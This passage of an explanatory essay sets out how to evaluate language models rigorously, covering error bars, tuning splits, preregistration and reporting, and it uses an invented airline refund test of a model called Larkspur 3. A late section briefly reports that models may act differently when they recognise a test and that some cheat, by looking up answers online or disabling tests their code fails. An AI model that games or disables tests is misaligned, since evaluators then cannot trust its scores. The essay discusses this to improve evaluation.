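The figures assume that the evaluator drew the items independently and at random, that one run doesn't affect another, and that the wordings are a random sample of those people would use. They also assume that a wording shifts the score equally on every item. The standard deviation of 5 points is only an illustration. Strong recent models seem to vary less on clearly stated questions. If the standard deviation were 1 point, using a single wording would raise the error only from 3.2 to 3.3.

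Adding more runs soon does little to reduce the error, because even with unlimited runs, differences between the 100 items would leave an error of √(0.09 / 100), or 3 points. If the airline instead used its 1,000 answers on 1,000 different requests, spread over the ten wordings, the error would fall to 2.1 points. But it then couldn't tell whether the model decides the same request the same way twice, so it makes sense to repeat at least some requests.

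The right error bar also depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If the airline cared only about these 100 requests and one wording, the variance between items would not count, and the error after ten runs would be √(0.012 / 100), or 1.1 points. The larger figures apply to next year's requests. NIST also found that two tests with the same average can differ in the way X and Y do. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but results on the table problems varied more between questions and less between repeats of the same question.

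Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The airline would have the same problem if many of its requests came from one cancelled flight.

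To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same items and analyse the difference in their scores on each one. Suppose a second model has the same variances as Larkspur 3, and each model answers every request ten times. If the two tend to do worse on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.5, the error on the difference between them is 3.4 points, compared with 4.5 if they had answered different requests. Small leads still take a lot of data to detect; in one of Miller's worked examples, an evaluator needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point lead.

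Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get a smaller error bar. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

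### Set-up, tuning and a fair human comparison

The evaluator also has to fix and publish the model's exact version, the company that serves it, the harness, the tools, the memory, the reasoning effort, the limit on reply length and the budget. Readers can then see why two scores differ, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

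Anyone who tunes a prompt has to use different items from those used for the final score. Suppose the airline tries 20 equally good prompts once each on its 100 requests. Variation between runs gives each score a standard error of √(0.12 / 100), or 3.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 76%, but the prompt that achieved it will average 70% on new requests.

The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for early experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 400 requests, the airline could use five for early experiments and 295 for tuning, and keep 100 unseen for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can be smaller when the set is very large.

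People who take the test for comparison should get the same instructions, items and tools as the model. If Larkspur 3 can search the fare rules, they should be able to search them too. They shouldn't be the same people who checked the items for clarity, an overlap that was a weakness of the human score on the car-wash pairs. Some should also see the same request twice, a few weeks apart, so that the airline can measure their consistency as well.

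Testing clerks and the model under identical conditions may still not put them on equal terms, because a clerk with ten years' experience of these rules has had practice that no instruction sheet can give the model. The airline should say whether it tested experienced clerks or new recruits, and ideally test both.

### Two scores and the transcripts

People interested in typical use will want a different set-up from those interested in what a model can do at its best. The simplest solution is to run both and print the scores side by side. The International Network separates marking from set-up, two issues that are often confused. It says evaluators should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but may use different prompts and settings for each model if they want to know what each can do.

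A best-effort score depends on how hard somebody tried, so evaluators should report how much time and money went into elicitation and who did the work. A company that spends a month tuning its own model and an afternoon on its rival's will get a comparison that favors its own model, even if it scores both fairly.

Releasing the transcripts lets outsiders look for problems that don't show in the score, such as a model misreading the format or the scoring program rejecting a correct answer. OpenAI's engineers discovered from logs that ARC-AGI-3's standard harness lacked memory. People who disagree about method can also use transcripts to look for patterns in the errors, such as a model approving every request that mentions a funeral.

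### How much of this evaluators do now

In Bean and colleagues' review, only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32% included a human baseline. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses newer benchmarks and many that companies released on their own.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the limit on reply length or the temperature. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, and the researchers may have missed details that a company gave elsewhere. But where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic details,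 while the outsiders' contained about 17% of them on average.

For 98% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 52% of the 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than 5%, the threshold used by Reuel and colleagues. That threshold doesn't account for chance, which can produce gaps of this size. If two teams each ran the airline's 100 requests once with the same prompt, their scores would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time.

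Official guidance began to fill the gap in 2026. In January, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with research on the reliability of agents. In August, NIST published another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations. An evaluation of its own would suit the airline better than a public benchmark.

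The International Network's July guide recommends many of the steps described here, including repeated runs, separate tuning items, error bars and full logs. But it covers only tests that software or another model can mark, and it leaves agents and the interpretation of results to other documents, though many current disputes are about those two subjects. NIST describes its practices as voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatory companies to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

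### Predicting success on new tasks

A model that scores 70% at one airline may score differently at another. Suppose Larkspur 3 is right on 90% of requests that involve a single rule and 40% of those in which rules conflict. If 60% of the first airline's requests involve a single rule and the rest involve conflicting rules, its average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%. An airline with 90% single-rule requests would get 85%. The two airlines might argue about the model even though it behaves the same way for both. If the report gave a score for each type of request, each airline could calculate an average for its own mix.

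Researchers can take this further by rating every item for the demands it makes and estimating how much each demand lowers the chance of success. A simple version is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b₁·D₁ − b₂·D₂

Here p is the chance of a correct decision, D₁ could be the number of rules that apply, and D₂ the number of dates to compare. The value of a reflects the model's general level, while b₁ and b₂ measure how much each demand lowers its performance. The evaluator fits the formula to one set of requests and checks its predictions on another. Bean and colleagues recommend rating GSM8K's school mathematics problems in this way, because their difficulty comes from both reading and reasoning. They cite work by Zhou and colleagues as an example to follow.

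Difficulty ratings based on what people find hard may be poor predictors of how models perform. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was for 22 models. On average, questions that their writers had labelled undergraduate level were about as hard for the models as those labelled graduate or expert level. NIST notes that the labels may also be wrong for people. Either way, a rating is useful only if it predicts results on questions that the evaluator didn't use to create it.

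### Committing to a plan in advance

Evaluators who have already seen the results can choose the prompt, the subset of items or the measure that suits them, sometimes without realising it. Preregistration, or recording the plan before collecting the data, makes such choices visible. Most jurisdictions require it for clinical trials. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a similar procedure for AI, in which evaluators register their goals, design and project plan and later explain any departures. It also points out that developers disclose very little, in the documents they publish with new models, about why they chose the benchmarks they report or whether they ran others.

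Li and colleagues fixed their analysis of the car-wash prompts in advance, so they couldn't present the one success in 12 comparisons as their only test.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter method. ("P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant.) Researchers register their prompts, settings, rules for handling unusable answers and criteria for choosing a model, then run the study on a model released afterward. This prevents them from tuning the analysis to that model's answers, and a result p-hacked on one model often fails to appear in another. The paper preregisters its own experiments as an example. The method suits claims about language models in general, but it can't settle an argument about a particular model already in use.

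Preregistration still seems rare. The records that Reuel and colleagues compiled on 635 benchmarks include a field for a link to a registered plan, and it is empty for all of them, although some plans may exist that weren't entered. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* also points out that preregistration can't guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to. For example, the airline could register a one-sided test, with only requests that deserve a refund, and follow the plan faithfully.

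### Studies that opponents design together

In the disputes over letter strings, kiwis and the Tower of Hanoi, each side published separate papers and chose its own conditions. Mitchell describes a similar dispute in developmental psychology. In 2007, researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, a second group, led by D. Scarf, noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. The group then varied which scenes included a bounce. When only one did, the infants preferred the helping or hindering puppet from that scene. When both did, the infants showed no preference.

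J. K. Hamlin, who led the original study, replied in 2015 that differences in Scarf's scenes might have hidden the climber's goal from the infants. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says such exchanges are common in psychology but rare in AI evaluation.

That dispute took 17 years. Opponents could save time by designing a study together and agreeing in advance on the items, the conditions and what each result would mean. No such study of a language model's reasoning seems to have appeared, but the letter-string dispute would suit one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu thought GPT-4 failed because it was bad at finding letters in a shuffled alphabet, while Lewis and Mitchell thought its skill at analogy was fragile.

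The two teams could give both people and models a tool that only names the next letter in the new alphabet. If the models then matched people, their earlier difficulty was probably in finding the next letter. If they still did much worse, the difficulty was probably in the analogy or in using the tool, and a simple lookup exercise could test whether they can use it. The teams might still disagree about whether a model that needs the tool has the ability, but they would have to say so before seeing the scores.

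### Costs, leaks and models that notice the test

Following the protocol multiplies the work of an evaluation. The airline's 1,000 answers are cheap if each request is short, but ten runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 could cost as much as $480,000. An evaluator with little money can still afford to write down the claim, sample at random and publish the set-up. After that, adding items usually improves precision more than adding runs, and repeating a random subset is enough for a rough estimate of consistency. The International Network says it is still an open question what to prioritise on a small budget.

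Even without contamination, tests also become less informative over time, because developers tend to keep the techniques that raise a popular score and models gradually become fitted to the test. Private items help against contamination. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme starts with image analysis, so it won't settle disputes about reasoning in text soon.

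Keeping test items secret conflicts with releasing transcripts. If Apple's River Crossing puzzles had been secret, outsiders would have had trouble discovering that some had no solution. The evaluator can publish the items after the test and draw new ones from the same population next time. Drawing new items is easy for an airline that receives requests every day but hard for someone who has to invent 100 puzzles. A test can also saturate, with all the leading models scoring so close to 100% that it no longer separates them. The share of items that a model gets right on every run (pass^k) may still separate them for a while, but eventually the evaluator needs harder items.

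Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Evaluators can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and the International Network says measuring this is still an open research problem. Real requests from last year's inbox probably give fewer clues that they are part of a test than invented puzzles do. Using them reduces the doubt, but no step in the protocol removes it.

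Some models also cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a test that their code fails. Evaluators can block internet access and check the transcripts, but they need to decide beforehand how to count runs in which a model cheated, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice.

Standard set-ups can also understate what new systems can do, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting a best-effort score alongside the standard one addresses this problem and still lets readers compare models over time.

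### A report form for Larkspur 3

Some fields already have reporting standards. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with 23 experts, covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The airline's report could fit on half a page. All the results below are invented. The margin on the typical-use score comes from the last row of the error table.

| Entry | Refund test of Larkspur 3 |
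|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model decides refund requests correctly; no claim about its method |
| Items | 100 written requests, drawn at random from last year's; no phone calls |
| Typical set-up | March version from the developer's own service; default temperature; medium reasoning effort; replies up to 4,000 tokens; fare-rule search; no web access or memory between requests |
| Wordings and runs | Instructions by ten writers, one run each; scores from 61% to 79% |
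| **Typical-use score** | **70% (95% interval 63% to 77%)** |
| **Best-effort score** | **84% (79% to 89%)**; ten runs with high reasoning effort, a date calculator and one prompt, which two people tuned for a week on 300 other requests |
| Consistency in typical use | 33 requests right on all ten runs, 5 wrong on all ten, 62 mixed |
| Controls | 100 partner requests with one fact changed: 64% correct. Across both sets, the model approved 81% of refunds that were due and 47% that were not (selectivity 0.34) |
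| People | 50 experienced clerks with the same requests, instructions and search tool; ten answers per request: 88% (84% to 92%) |
| Scoring | Software compared each decision with one that two supervisors had agreed on beforehand |
| Plan | Registered before the first run; no changes |
| Problems | In 4 of 1,000 typical-use runs, the model wrote that it might be in a test; all four counted |
| Transcripts | All public, without customers' names |
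| Not tested | Other airlines' rules; requests in other languages |
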